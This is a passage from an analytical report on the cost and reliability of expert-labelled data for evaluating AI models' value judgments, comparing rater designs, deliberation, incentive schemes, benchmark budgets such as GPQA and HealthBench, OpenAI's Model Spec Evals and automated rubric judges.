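A more worrying exception is when label errors favour the worse model. Suppose that, out of 100 dilemmas, only model A is right on 17 and only model B is right on 13, so A is better by 4 points. The labels come from a philosopher whose judgments tend to resemble B's answers. She labels 75 percent of the dilemmas that only A gets right correctly, and 95 percent of those that only B gets right. A's measured lead is then 17 × 0.5 − 13 × 0.9, or −3.2 points. B appears to be the better model, and having her label more dilemmas would only make this false result look more certain.

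A majority vote of five experts with the same error rates would put A ahead again by half a point, but only if they erred independently, which five philosophers of the same school probably wouldn't. Experts who lean in different directions would help here, and a team can include them without paying for five labels on every dilemma.

### Simulations that favour more raters

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They fitted a simulator to seven datasets with several human ratings per item, including 107,620 social media comments rated for toxicity and 3,057 tweets rated for offensiveness. The simulator generates ratings from an imaginary panel, a model A whose ratings follow the same distribution as the panel's, and a model B whose ratings have some distortion added. A good test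 should detect that A is better. The team varied the number of items and the number of ratings per item, up to 100 and beyond, and checked when the difference became significant.

The results depended on the metric. For mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean rating of an item and the panel's, spending on more ratings per item helped more than spending on more items. Even with 1,000 items, the test needed at least 25 raters on each. The same was true of a metric that compares the whole distribution of ratings. For a third metric, which counts the items on which one model came closer to the panel than the other, extra items helped more. If model A misses the panel's average by 0.10 and model B misses it by 0.12, a slightly more accurate average will usually still leave A closer, so extra raters add little.

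Much of the conflict with Dorner and Hardt disappears once estimating the majority verdict is distinguished from estimating how experts split. One expert's vote is a noisy but usable clue to the majority verdict, but it gives almost no information about whether the split is 90 to 10 or 60 to 40. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, extended the work to categorical ratings. It again supported using more raters per item, more than ten on each, and found that 1,000 ratings or fewer in total could be enough.

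These studies assume that ratings of different items are independent, but in practice the same people rate many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, dropped this assumption by resampling real raters along with their rating habits. They ran their analysis on the toxicity comments used earlier, on 350 chatbot conversations all rated for safety by the same 123 people, and on 4,554 items rated for offensiveness by people in 21 countries. They tested eight metrics, with budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and 1 to 100 raters per item.

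Here are some of the results when the worse model had 30 percent of its ratings altered at random:

| Data and metric | Ratings needed, raters not tracked | Ratings needed, raters tracked | Best raters per item, not tracked and tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, accuracy against the most common rating | 500 | 2,500 | 1 and 1 |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 500 | 1,000 | 9 and 20 |
| Chatbot safety, accuracy | 5,000 | 5,000 | 40 and 40 |
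| Chatbot safety, mean absolute error | 1,000 | 1,000 | 40 and 100 |

Tracking raters raises the budget because a person's habits carry over from item to item. A strict rater is strict on all 20 comments in a batch, so the 20 ratings contain less information than ratings from 20 different people, and a test that doesn't account for this overstates its precision. The team tried only nine budgets, so a fivefold increase may be somewhat smaller or larger, but the effect can be large. When the worse model had only 20 percent of its ratings altered, accuracy on the chatbot conversations needed 25,000 ratings without tracking raters, and even 50,000 were not enough with tracking.

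Copying these panel sizes for value dilemmas would be a mistake. The simulated models' responses vary as much as those of a panel of people, so some of the benefit of more ratings comes from averaging out the models' own noise, which evaluators can do more cheaply by repeating the questions. The best design for mean absolute error on the chatbot data also has 100 people rate only ten conversations, and ten dilemmas would leave nearly every kind of value conflict untested. The raters in these datasets are members of the public rather than experts. Twenty-five ratings on each of 1,000 dilemmas would cost $187,500 in pay at $7.50 for a physician's three-minute vote, and $625,000 at $25 for a 15-minute verdict.

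The lesson about habits does carry over, and it probably matters more for experts, because expert panels are so small.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers from four language models to invented mental health messages. The psychiatrists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy, correctness and the severity of possible harm. They spent 90 minutes together going over the scales and practising on examples, then worked alone and produced 8,640 ratings.

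The three psychiatrists agreed very little. The intraclass correlation, here the share of variation in ratings that reflects real differences between answers, ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly the model states its limits) to 0.295 for active listening. Under a common guideline, anything below 0.40 is poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the range to between 0.223 and 0.556. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, reaching the "excellent" level of 0.75 would take seven or eight psychiatrists for active listening and about 32 for boundaries.

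The study also measured the average distance of the ratings from their mean. This was 0.598 points for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for answers about ADHD. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the areas of greatest disagreement, although ratings of answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations varied slightly more, at 0.602. The difference between suicide and ADHD is real but imprecisely estimated, with a 95 percent interval from 0.02 to 0.26 points.

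A low intraclass correlation can also occur when the answers are all about equally good, because the raters then have little real difference to detect. That may explain part of the result, but it can't explain all of it, because the psychiatrists disagreed in a consistent direction. On boundaries, Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4. Rater A averaged 3.8 on this factor, and Rater C averaged 2.1.

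Such habits need a third term in the variance:

variance = V_b / n + V_w / (n × k) + V_r / R

V_r is the variance between experts' habitual leanings, and R is the number of different experts in the whole project. Adding dilemmas shrinks the first two terms but not the third. On boundaries, the two published averages imply that the three psychiatrists' averages have a standard deviation of at least 0.84 points. Dividing by √3 gives a standard error of about half a point on a five-point scale, which would be the same if the three had rated 36,000 answers.

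Some of this cancels out when evaluators compare two models, because a strict rater marks both down, but a rater's preference for one style of answer doesn't. Rater C wanted the model to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional, so a model that always said this would gain a lot from Rater C and little from Rater A. The ranking of the two models could then depend on who was on the panel.

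The third term depends on R and not on k, so a team can reduce it without buying more labels. If 20 psychiatrists each rated a share of the answers, the standard error from their leanings would fall from about 0.5 to 0.2 points. The extra cost is in recruiting and training. At $300 per paid trial, trying out 20 experts costs $6,000, compared with $900 for three. That seems a good price for removing more than half of an error that nothing else can reduce. MoReBench, with 53 experts, is much less exposed to this error than a panel of three that labels everything.

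### Whether better protocols would have helped

Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists afterwards and concluded that the disagreement was principled. Rater A looked first for anything that could hurt someone and passed most answers that avoided it. Rater B asked whether the person would go on to seek help, so a safe but cold answer counted as a failure. Rater C stressed how little a model can know about a user's culture and circumstances, so wanted explicit warnings. On this view, averaging their ratings produces a compromise that none of them believes in. More calibration could also make the ratings worse, because experts who talk until they agree may only be conforming to the group.

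The interviews make this explanation plausible, but they took place after the ratings, and people are good at finding principles to explain choices they have already made. The direction of the harm scale is also unclear. Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every factor, yet they interpret Rater C's high harm scores (4.7 and 4.8) as meaning that the answers were more dangerous. If 5 meant safest, Rater C thought the answers were harmless but inadequate, which is a less unified outlook than the one they describe. They call their result an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels.

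The opposing view is that a better protocol would have removed much of the disagreement. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, most of whom were at some risk of suicide. Three of six trained clinicians independently rated each conversation using a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked a direct question about suicidal thoughts. The answers determined ratings on five dimensions. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 (95 percent interval 0.71 to 0.82), and all three clinicians gave the same rating 74.7 percent of the time. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) had reported relatively low agreement among 15 clinicians in an earlier round and described plans for more training and calibration in response. *VERA-MH* (2026), a later account of the same test,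 attributes agreement between clinicians and automated judges partly to narrower questions asked in a fixed order.

Agreement on suicide was among the worst in one study and good in the other. Each study's design made its result more likely. Jafari and colleagues chose psychiatrists with different orientations and asked them for broad impressions. Bentley and colleagues used clinicians who all worked for one company, Spring Health, where most of the authors also work, and gave them feedback after every 30 conversations. Even then, the most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. Bentley and colleagues think clearer definitions would reduce the remaining disagreement.

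Agreement depends heavily on the question. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026), three people labelled the same 100 everyday dilemmas. They reached a kappa of 0.92 on which option benefits the person described, which is close to a factual question, and 0.71 on whether that person plays a good, bad or neutral role.

The psychiatrists' dispute about boundaries could be split in the same way, into whether the answer states that it comes from an AI and whether it refers the user to a professional. Raters A and C would probably agree on both questions. They would still disagree about how much a missing statement matters, so somebody would have to choose its weight. A structured form moves the value judgment from the people who fill it in to the people who write it. This makes the labels more consistent but hides the disagreement from anyone who looks only at the agreement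 statistic.

### Deliberation as a purchase

Discussion among experts is another way to increase agreement. In the five-expert design costed earlier, it raises the pay for each dilemma from $375 to $1,250, so the same money would pay for independent verdicts on 3.3 times as many dilemmas.

For ranking models, discussion among experts is rarely worth its price. If five experts each err independently 20 percent of the time, their majority is wrong about 6 percent of the time, which raises the required sample by 28 percent compared with perfect labels. A discussion that corrected every error would save only that extra 28 percent, but it would more than triple the price per dilemma. It would break even only if it corrected every error and the majority would otherwise have been wrong at least 23 percent of the time. That could happen if all five experts had missed the same consideration and one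 of them remembered it during the discussion.

How much discussion increases agreement depends on why the experts disagreed. In *FactPICO* (2024), evaluators checked plain-language summaries of medical research for factual errors. After they discussed their disagreements, agreement was also high on 15 new documents that they rated separately. Since they had not discussed those documents, this is good evidence that they had learned a shared way of interpreting the task. On harder judgments, the gain is smaller or less clear. In TASTE, for example, discussion raised agreement only among confident labels.

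A rise in agreement can also be weak evidence of reliability. In *DeliChess* (2026), trainees labelled remarks from conversations about chess puzzles, then revised their labels after seeing the reference labels. Their average kappa with the reference rose from 0.494 to 0.884. *DeliChess* cautions against treating the second figure as a measure of independent reliability, since the trainees had seen the answers. A similar problem arises when an expert revises a label after hearing a confident colleague.

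Discussion makes the experts' labels less independent. If five revised labels have a correlation of 0.8, they carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. The team also can no longer use them to measure how much the label depends on which experts took part, and would need a second panel to find out. Recording every expert's verdict before the discussion and publishing both sets would partly address this.

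Discussion may improve judgments more than averaging does. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) compared paper ratings from groups of three language models with human experts' verdicts. The rating each group agreed on was more accurate than the average of its members' initial ratings, but the effect was small (a quarter of a standard deviation). Seniority and politeness can affect discussions among people, so this is only weak evidence about an expert panel.

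Discussion seems more worthwhile when the team uses it selectively. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), experts gave matching answers on 326 of 500 items about cancer patients' records. Adjudication made another 143 usable, and the study excluded the remaining 31. This increased the number of usable items by 44 percent, with extra work on at most 174 items. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) used discussion even more selectively. Three people rated how demanding each test question was, and they met to discuss only the questions on which their ratings differed by two or more points. A majority vote settled the others.

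A discussion can also produce a rule that later raters use. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), small groups of crowdworkers discussed difficult items and had to propose a guideline before they could leave. The researchers then added five guidelines to the instructions for rating toxicity and six to those for rating how similar two words are. If five experts spent 12.5 hours discussing ten dilemmas and wrote a rule that prevented misreadings in the next 500, the $1,250 discussion would cost $2.50 for each of those 500.

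### When the split is the better label

Consensus makes sense when the experts disagree because someone misread the dilemma, lacked a fact or didn't know a rule. It also makes sense when somebody has to act on the result. For example, a hospital must either withdraw life support or continue it, even if the experts are split 70 to 30.

When experts understand the case, have heard one another's reasons and still disagree, the distribution of votes is a better target than the majority answer. Scoring a model against the majority would penalise it for an answer that 40 percent of experts accept. With the distribution, evaluators can check whether a model identifies a case as contested and whether it ever chooses an action that almost no expert would defend. Jafari and colleagues also suggest asking experts to state their general approach before they start, so that each rating can be linked to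 an outlook. With only one expert per outlook, evaluators couldn't tell whether a rating reflected the outlook or the individual. Recruiting five experts for each of three outlooks would require a panel of 15.

Measuring how experts split on a dilemma takes many experts. If the true split is 70 to 30, the standard error on the 70 is about 20 percentage points with five experts, 9 with 25 and 5 with 100. Five experts are enough to show that a dilemma is contested, but not to estimate the split precisely. Evaluators can still test a model's overall calibration with small panels by grouping many dilemmas on which the model predicted a similar split and pooling the votes.

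A team with $60,000 could therefore begin with a pilot in which ten experts vote separately on 40 dilemmas, which costs $14,000 at the prices in the first example. The votes would give rough estimates of the variances in the allocation formula, and a short discussion of the most divided cases would help separate misreadings from differences in values. The remaining $46,000 would pay for another 263 dilemmas, each voted on by three experts chosen in rotation from as large a pool as the team can train.

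## How the cost and size compare with other expert-written data

A thousand dilemmas and $255 in pay per reviewed rubric are both ordinary figures for tests that experts write by hand, although the dataset is small by machine learning standards and the pay sounds high. Value data differs more from other expert-written data in how a team can check the experts' work and how much AI developers want to buy it.

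### Questions with one right answer

GPQA (2023) contains 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. An expert wrote each question, and two other experts in the same field and three people from outside it tried to answer. Writing a question took about 30 minutes, each expert's attempt about 15 and each outsider's about 20, for a total of about two hours. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the pay at about $95 an hour, or $190 per question. The whole GPQA set cost about $120,000, not counting its lead researcher's salary. That is about $268 per question, which is more than $190 partly because the total includes questions that failed the checks. The cost is about $606 for each of the 198 questions in the most reliable subset, which evaluators use most.

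The experts who tested the questions gave the writer's answer 65 percent of the time. In a quarter of the other cases, they later described how they had gone wrong, and counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74 percent. Scientists who disagree can often find out which of them made the mistake, but two philosophers who disagree about breaking a promise usually can't, even after a long discussion.

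*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is larger, with 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. The organizers offered prizes of $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. This averages $200 per question, but for nearly 2,000 of the questions, contributors could earn only co-authorship of the paper.

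Contributors made over 70,000 attempts to submit a question. The AI models used as a filter failed to answer about 13,000 of these correctly, and 2,500 questions made it into the final set. The prizes come to about $7 per attempt. If an attempt took half an hour, contributors earned an average of $14 an hour, far less than GPQA paid. Offering prizes and authorship keeps the cost of expert work low because most contributors receive neither.

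The filter also lets through questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers correctly appears to fail. If 5 percent of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and all of them passed, they would make up 27 percent of the 13,000 questions that went to human reviewers. Those reviewers weren't expected to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. Later audits by the organizers put expert disagreement with the answers at 15.4 percent overall and about 18 percent in biology, chemistry and health. An outside audit of biology and chemistry questions, which Jin and colleagues cite, found that 29 percent conflicted with published research.

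The same thing could happen with value dilemmas. A team that keeps only the dilemmas on which models disagree with its expert will collect hard cases, but also the expert's most eccentric verdicts.

FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, is an expensive example. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, flying buttress, cited job postings that offered $300 to $1,000 per problem and guessed that the project cost $400,000 to $2 million, assuming about 1,000 problems. The first full version had 350, so payments at those rates would have been $105,000 to $350,000, plus salaries.

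Even these problems contained many errors, although mathematicians had vetted all of them before publication. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 update corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42 percent in total.

These three sets are now more useful as examples of how to build a test than as tests of the best models. Jin and colleagues put leading models above 90 percent on GPQA in June 2026, so that set, which took $120,000 of expert work, stopped separating the best models in under three years. They put leading models at roughly 40 to 50 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, up from a best score of 13.4 percent when the exam came out in January 2025. QbitAI (September 2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where the best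 score had been about 5 percent in July 2025.

### Rubrics and finished work

Rubrics let experts test open-ended answers, so rubric-based datasets are a closer comparison for value data. For HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations. That is about 19 conversations per physician, which matches the average number of rubrics per MoReBench expert. HealthBench is five times as large as MoReBench because OpenAI recruited five times as many experts.

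For *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) had 38 specialists in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting create 80 tasks, such as writing an investment memo on how bonds have funded vaccination. Each specialist spent 10 to 20 hours per task writing it and its criteria, then grading three models' responses, which comes to 800 to 1,600 hours for all 80. Wang and colleagues don't give an hourly rate, but they say it often exceeded what the same specialists earn in full-time jobs. At $85 an hour, a task would cost $850 to $1,700, three to seven times as much as the reviewed rubric in the earlier estimate.

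Most of this money pays for a harder task rather than a better label, because someone has to find the documents and work out what a good report would contain. The relevant facts of a moral dilemma usually fit on one page, so spending ten hours on each dilemma would make sense only if the expert had to research something, such as the law on treating a minor without a parent's consent.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can do people's jobs, using 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the request and a finished piece of work for each task, which then went through an average of five human reviews. A task would take a professional 8.6 hours on average, which is worth $391 at the median wage for the occupation. The full set comes to about 11,400 hours and $516,000 before any reviews. Patwardhan and colleagues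 say only that the experts were "well compensated".

GDPval's main score also requires new expert work for every new model. On a subset of 220 tasks, experts compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. Each model did every task three times, and three people graded each version, making 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, but a grader's first look at a task took 109 minutes, worth $86 at median wages. If every comparison took that long, testing one model would cost about $170,000. A rubric for a moral dilemma has a one-time cost of a few hundred dollars, and an automated judge can then apply it to any number of models.

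Two rubric projects have published enough about their spending to check the $255 estimate. *LexRubric* (2026) paid each of three legal experts $44 to $74 per item. Its 872 items cost about $154,000, or $177 each. The final set may be smaller, because it has 12,337 criteria and an average of 19 per item, which works out to about 650 items. If the team rejected the rest, each usable item cost about $237.

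*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) reports a much lower cost. Twenty clinicians produced 3,108 accepted rubrics for judging AI-written notes on patient visits. Each rubric took about 18 minutes, or $29.50 at $100 an hour. These rubrics mostly list what a note should mention, such as the treatment plan. The clinicians found patients' emotions among the hardest things to turn into criteria, so rubrics for value conflicts would probably take longer than 18 minutes.

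| Set | Items | Experts | Expert time per item | Pay or cost | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 448 questions | One writer and two expert testers per question | About 1 hour, plus 1 hour from outsiders | About $95 an hour, $120,000 in total | Experts and outsiders try to answer |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 questions | Nearly 1,000 contributors | Not disclosed | $500,000 in prizes | Models must fail, then experts review |
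| FrontierMath | 338 problems after corrections | Over 60 mathematicians | Not disclosed | $300 to $1,000 per problem, according to a forum comment | Mathematicians vet each problem |
| HealthBench | 5,000 conversations | 262 physicians | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Physicians also grade responses |
| ProfBench | 80 tasks | 38 professionals | 10 to 20 hours | Not disclosed | Reviewers approve every stage |
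| GDPval | 1,320 tasks | Number not disclosed | 8.6 hours of work, plus reviews | Not disclosed | Five reviews on average |
| *LexRubric* | 872 items | Three per item | Not disclosed | $154,000 in total | Three rounds by different experts |
| MoReBench | 1,000 dilemmas | 53 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | A second expert revises each rubric |
| VALUEPRISM | 50 dilemmas | 25 voters, plus reviewers | 30 minutes of voting | Voters unpaid | Two physicians approve each case |

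MoReBench is a normal size for an expert-written dataset and is larger than several well-known ones. VALUEPRISM is small, but ProfBench has only 30 more items, even though it took at least 30 times as many expert hours as VALUEPRISM's voting.

Experts' first drafts seem to need a lot of repair in every field. ProfBench's reviewers marked 41 percent of criteria as needing improvement, and Epoch AI corrected or removed 42 percent of the FrontierMath problems. Zhu and Lazar found that 44 percent of the MoReBench rubrics they examined broke the project's own rule. The similarity of these numbers is a coincidence, since a vague criterion and a wrong answer are different faults. A team budgeting for value data should probably still expect to rewrite a large share of it, and rewriting costs less before publication, which is when ProfBench did it.

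### Why bonuses need an answer key

GPQA paid question writers a bonus for each expert who answered correctly and another for each outsider who answered incorrectly. With two experts and three outsiders, the most these bonuses could add to the writer's base fee was

2 × e + 3 × n

where e is the bonus for a correct expert and n is the bonus for an incorrect outsider. If both were $20, for example, a question that passed every test would earn the writer an extra $100, and a question that failed every test would earn only the base fee.

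Writers would write easy questions if they earned a bonus only when experts answered correctly. A bonus only for outsiders' failures would let them write confusing questions or supply wrong answers. To earn both bonuses, they have to write a difficult question whose answer other experts can find independently.

The same bonuses would reward the wrong things if experts were writing value dilemmas. Suppose a philosopher earns $20 for each of two colleagues who agree with her verdict. She would earn an average of $38 for a dilemma on which 95 percent of philosophers take her side, but $24 for one on which 60 percent do. She would make more money by avoiding the real conflicts that evaluators need. A bonus when the public disagrees with her would pay her to hold unpopular opinions.

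Paying the colleagues for agreement would distort their votes too. If a physician expects 70 percent of the panel to vote to continue treatment but thinks stopping is right, an honest vote has a 30 percent chance of matching another panel member's. With a $20 bonus for a match, an honest vote earns $6 on average and a vote to continue earns $14. Physicians who switched their votes to earn the bonus would increase agreement, so the panel would look more reliable even though its votes were less honest.

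Jin and colleagues argue that a reviewer on a flat fee loses nothing by approving a doubtful question, so two reviewers may both approve it without much thought. For their own benchmark of 899 questions, they have two reviewers compete for a bonus, which goes to the higher-scoring review if its score clears a minimum. The minimum prevents the reviewers from agreeing to make little effort and leaving the bonus to chance. Jin and colleagues also audit 5 to 10 percent of approved questions and penalize both reviewers of any question found to be flawed.

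They prove that careful work pays for every reviewer if

B > ΔC / Δp

where B is the bonus, ΔC is the most that careful work can cost a reviewer in extra effort, and Δp is the smallest increase in the chance of winning that careful work brings. If careful work costs $20 worth of extra time and raises the chance of winning by at least 40 percentage points, the bonus has to exceed $50.

The proof assumes that extra effort produces better reviews and that the scores at least roughly reflect this. That could be true for some of the work on a value rubric. A senior editor can tell whether a reviewer noticed that one criterion tests two things or repeats another. But the editor can score a reviewer's opinion that loyalty deserves a weight of +3 only by comparing it with the editor's own opinion. A team could therefore pay bonuses for careful editing and a flat hourly rate for the moral judgments.

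Without an answer key, teams have to rely on choosing good experts and checking the form of their work. ProfBench's specialists had to pass a test of expertise and attention to detail before joining. MoReBench's check with opposite conclusions can reveal a biased rubric without anyone having to decide which conclusion is right.

Some teams let a senior person make the final decision. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of auditing tasks that took a little over 1,100 hours of auditors' time, a senior auditor settled disagreements and corrected errors. The paper reports no agreement statistic because the auditors developed much of their feedback together in discussions. Letting one person decide is reasonable in a field with written standards, but in ethics it would mean that the whole set reflected one philosopher's views.

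### What AI developers spend and buy

No good statistics exist on what the laboratories spend on expert data. *Feeding the machine*, a feature article on the industry, reports rough estimates from investors and insiders of over $10 billion a year, most of it from about five companies. *Data Annotator Recruiting for AI Labs*, a guide on a recruiting company's site, repeats a figure of roughly $1 billion a year for each major laboratory, or about $5 billion for the same five companies. That figure came through micro1, which sells such data, so it isn't disinterested either.

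Revenue at one vendor, Mercor, suggests total spending is at least in the billions of dollars. Based on the earlier figures, Mercor's revenue from companies that build large AI models was about $560 million in the first half of 2026. In June, its total revenue was running at $2 billion a year, according to 茄子.

Most of this money seems to buy professional skills. In *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, Hornstein and Weinberg describe lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs who grade models' answers. 茄子 gives legal reasoning, medical analysis and complex programming as examples of what customers need. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes that "Labs want models that do economically valuable work" and that the United States has more than 800 occupations, all with tasks that nobody has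 yet tested models on.

The public benchmarks show the same priorities. GDPval covers the sectors that contribute most to the US economy and, within them, the occupations that earn the most in total and mostly involve digital work. Humanity's Last Exam told its reviewers to reject any question about what is ethical by scoring it zero. It accepted philosophy questions that had an objectively correct answer, so a contributor could ask what Kant wrote about lying.

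This evidence doesn't prove that laboratories buy little value data. They may collect it privately, and some of the medical and legal work must involve value conflicts. For example, a doctor who grades an answer about stopping chemotherapy is making a value judgment, even if the work is billed as "medical analysis". Neither spending estimate separates value judgments from other work, so outsiders can't tell how large that share is.

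### OpenAI's Model Spec Evals

OpenAI tests its models against its Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company wants them to behave, including when instructions conflict. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (March 2026), Guo and Wolfe released 596 prompts that test 225 of the document's clauses. The prompts cover every policy section, but only for text conversations.

Each prompt is a short conversation with a short rubric. In one, a developer instructs the model to reply with a single haiku no matter what, and a user then asks for three haikus to choose from. The rubric requires exactly one haiku. The Model Spec settles this conflict by ranking developers above users, so checking whether the model followed the rule doesn't require expertise in philosophy.

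Models such as GPT-5 helped write the prompts and rubrics. At least one researcher then reviewed each prompt for realism and for whether it tested the clause, and people checked each rubric for correctness. The team also wrote hypothetical responses, which people labelled as compliant or not, and checked whether scores from the rubric matched the labels. When they didn't, someone investigated whether the rubric, the automated judge or the human label was wrong. Researchers could test value rubrics the same way, using responses that nearly every expert would accept or reject.

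To score a model, an automated judge reads the Model Spec, the conversation and the rubric, and rates the response from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the response counts as compliant if the median rating is 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied on 72 percent of prompts, o3 on 80 percent, GPT-5 Thinking on 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87 percent.

Guo and Wolfe call the result a "zoomed-out, low-resolution view" of how well models follow the document, a description that fits the sample of 596 prompts. The 17-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking is far too large to be chance. But if two models get different results on 15 percent of the prompts, the smallest gap the sample can reliably detect is about 4 points, so the 2-point drop from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4 Thinking could easily be noise.

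The average clause has fewer than three prompts, too few to show much about how well a model follows that clause. A model that follows a clause 80 percent of the time will get a perfect score on three independent prompts about half the time. Guo and Wolfe also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since they don't weight the prompts by importance or by how often such situations occur. The prompts are everyday requests rather than attempts to trick the model, which probably raises the scores.

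Labels based on a written policy also go out of date when the policy changes. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values and removed much of its detailed style guidance. OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgment in cases the instructions don't cover. If so, future versions of the test will need more prompts that no clause settles, and a researcher won't be able to label those only by checking the text.

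Comparable information about other companies is harder to find. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, writes that only OpenAI and Anthropic have published model specifications. Google DeepMind wrote rules for an earlier system, Sparrow, but Chan says it's unclear whether they still apply. He describes the evidence that models follow their specifications as patchy, partly because readers often can't tell which evaluation, if any, covers a given behaviour. He adds that it's easier to check whether a model never produces certain content than whether it balances two competing principles well. Evaluators who report only what they can measure easily will therefore tend to leave out value conflicts.

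### Whether money is the limit

Cost clearly isn't what keeps large laboratories' value datasets small. AI developers paid Mercor about $3 million a day in the first half of 2026. Writing 6,750 dilemmas with reviewed rubrics, ten for each of the 675 kinds of conflict counted earlier, would cost an estimated $3.3 million in total. Expanding the Model Spec Evals to ten prompts per clause would take about 1,650 more prompts and cost roughly $800,000, even at a vendor's price for reviewed rubrics.

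At $490 per usable rubric, a set the size of MoReBench would cost a client about $490,000, four times what GPQA cost. Few philosophy departments could pay that. But paying VALUEPRISM's volunteer physicians would have cost less than $4,000, so even small grants would help some university teams.

Even laboratories that can afford expert labels might see little point in buying ones that another panel would contradict, but disagreement among experts didn't stop OpenAI. It paid for thousands of comparisons for GDPval, although the professionals grading them agreed with one another only 71 percent of the time. It also recruited 262 physicians for HealthBench, although physicians often disagree about complex health questions. Disagreement probably explains why Humanity's Last Exam excluded ethics, since its organizers wanted answers that a computer could mark.

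Demand seems to be a better explanation. OpenAI paid for expert data on medicine and office work, which its customers pay for, even though agreement was imperfect. For data on its own rules of conduct, it used models to help with the drafting and its own researchers to review the results. Another reason for the small number of prompts, according to Guo and Wolfe, is that the company has more detailed tests for particular problems. They also plan to add more prompts. Still, OpenAI could have bought a large set of expert value judgments if it had wanted one.

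Once someone wants the data, review limits how quickly it can be produced. The 20 clinicians in the study of clinical rubrics contributed 919 hours over five months, or about two hours a week each. At that pace, 20 philosophers who need three hours per rubric and keep 80 percent of their dilemmas would take almost two years to finish 1,000. Higher pay would help, but the most qualified people often have good jobs and little spare time. A laboratory could instead hire five philosophers full-time, at 35 hours a week each. They would finish 1,000 dilemmas in about five months, but the labels would then depend on the views of only five people.

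## Using automated judges and model-written drafts to stretch expert labels

When expert hours are scarce, a team can use a language model to apply an expert's rubric to new answers, predict what experts would say about dilemmas they haven't seen, draft rubrics for experts to edit, or choose which dilemmas most need expert review. Each of these saves some expert work, though usually less than it first appears.

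### Judges that apply an expert's rubric

Without an automated judge, experts have to score the answers of every new model. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business decisions in which experts scored the models' answers, warns that adding newer models becomes less feasible as the organisation loses access to those experts. A written rubric avoids this problem, because another model can apply it to any number of answers.

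*MoReBench* tested automated judges on 7,176 yes-or-no decisions that two experts had made about answers to 100 dilemmas. The team took one expert's marks, chosen at random, as the reference and had various language models make the same decisions. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting came closest, with a macro-F1 of 77.5, and cost $156. GPT-oss-120b scored 76.3 and cost $1.91, so the team used it for everything else. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2 and cost $259. Each macro-F1 reported here is the lowest of five, one for each of the three models that wrote the answers and one for each of two types of dilemma, which makes it harder for a judge that is unfair to one model to score well.

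A score of 76 means the judge differs from the expert on roughly one decision in four, if "yes" and "no" are about equally common. If the two experts' kappa of 0.75 is accurate, they agreed on about seven decisions in eight, so a second expert would agree with the first more often than the judge does. If the judge's errors don't depend on which model wrote the answer, they favor no model, but they reduce the measured gap between models: a real gap of 10 points in the share of criteria met would look like about 5.

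A judge biased toward its own writing would be a worse problem. GPT-oss-120b, the judge in *MoReBench*, also graded its own answers. They met fewer criteria than the smaller GPT-oss-20b's answers in all five categories, which is some evidence against a strong bias toward its own writing.

Scoring 300 answers costs $1.91, or less than a cent per answer. A team can therefore test many more models, or score ten answers per dilemma instead of one, but it still has the same number of dilemmas. Suppose a model's score has a standard deviation of 12 points between dilemmas and 8 points between repeated answers to the same dilemma. With 100 dilemmas and one answer to each, the standard error is 1.4 points. Ten answers to each would cost about $6 to judge and lower the standard error to 1.23, but more answers could never lower it below 1.2. Four hundred dilemmas with one answer each would lower it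 to 0.7, but the 300 extra rubrics would cost $76,500 in expert pay.

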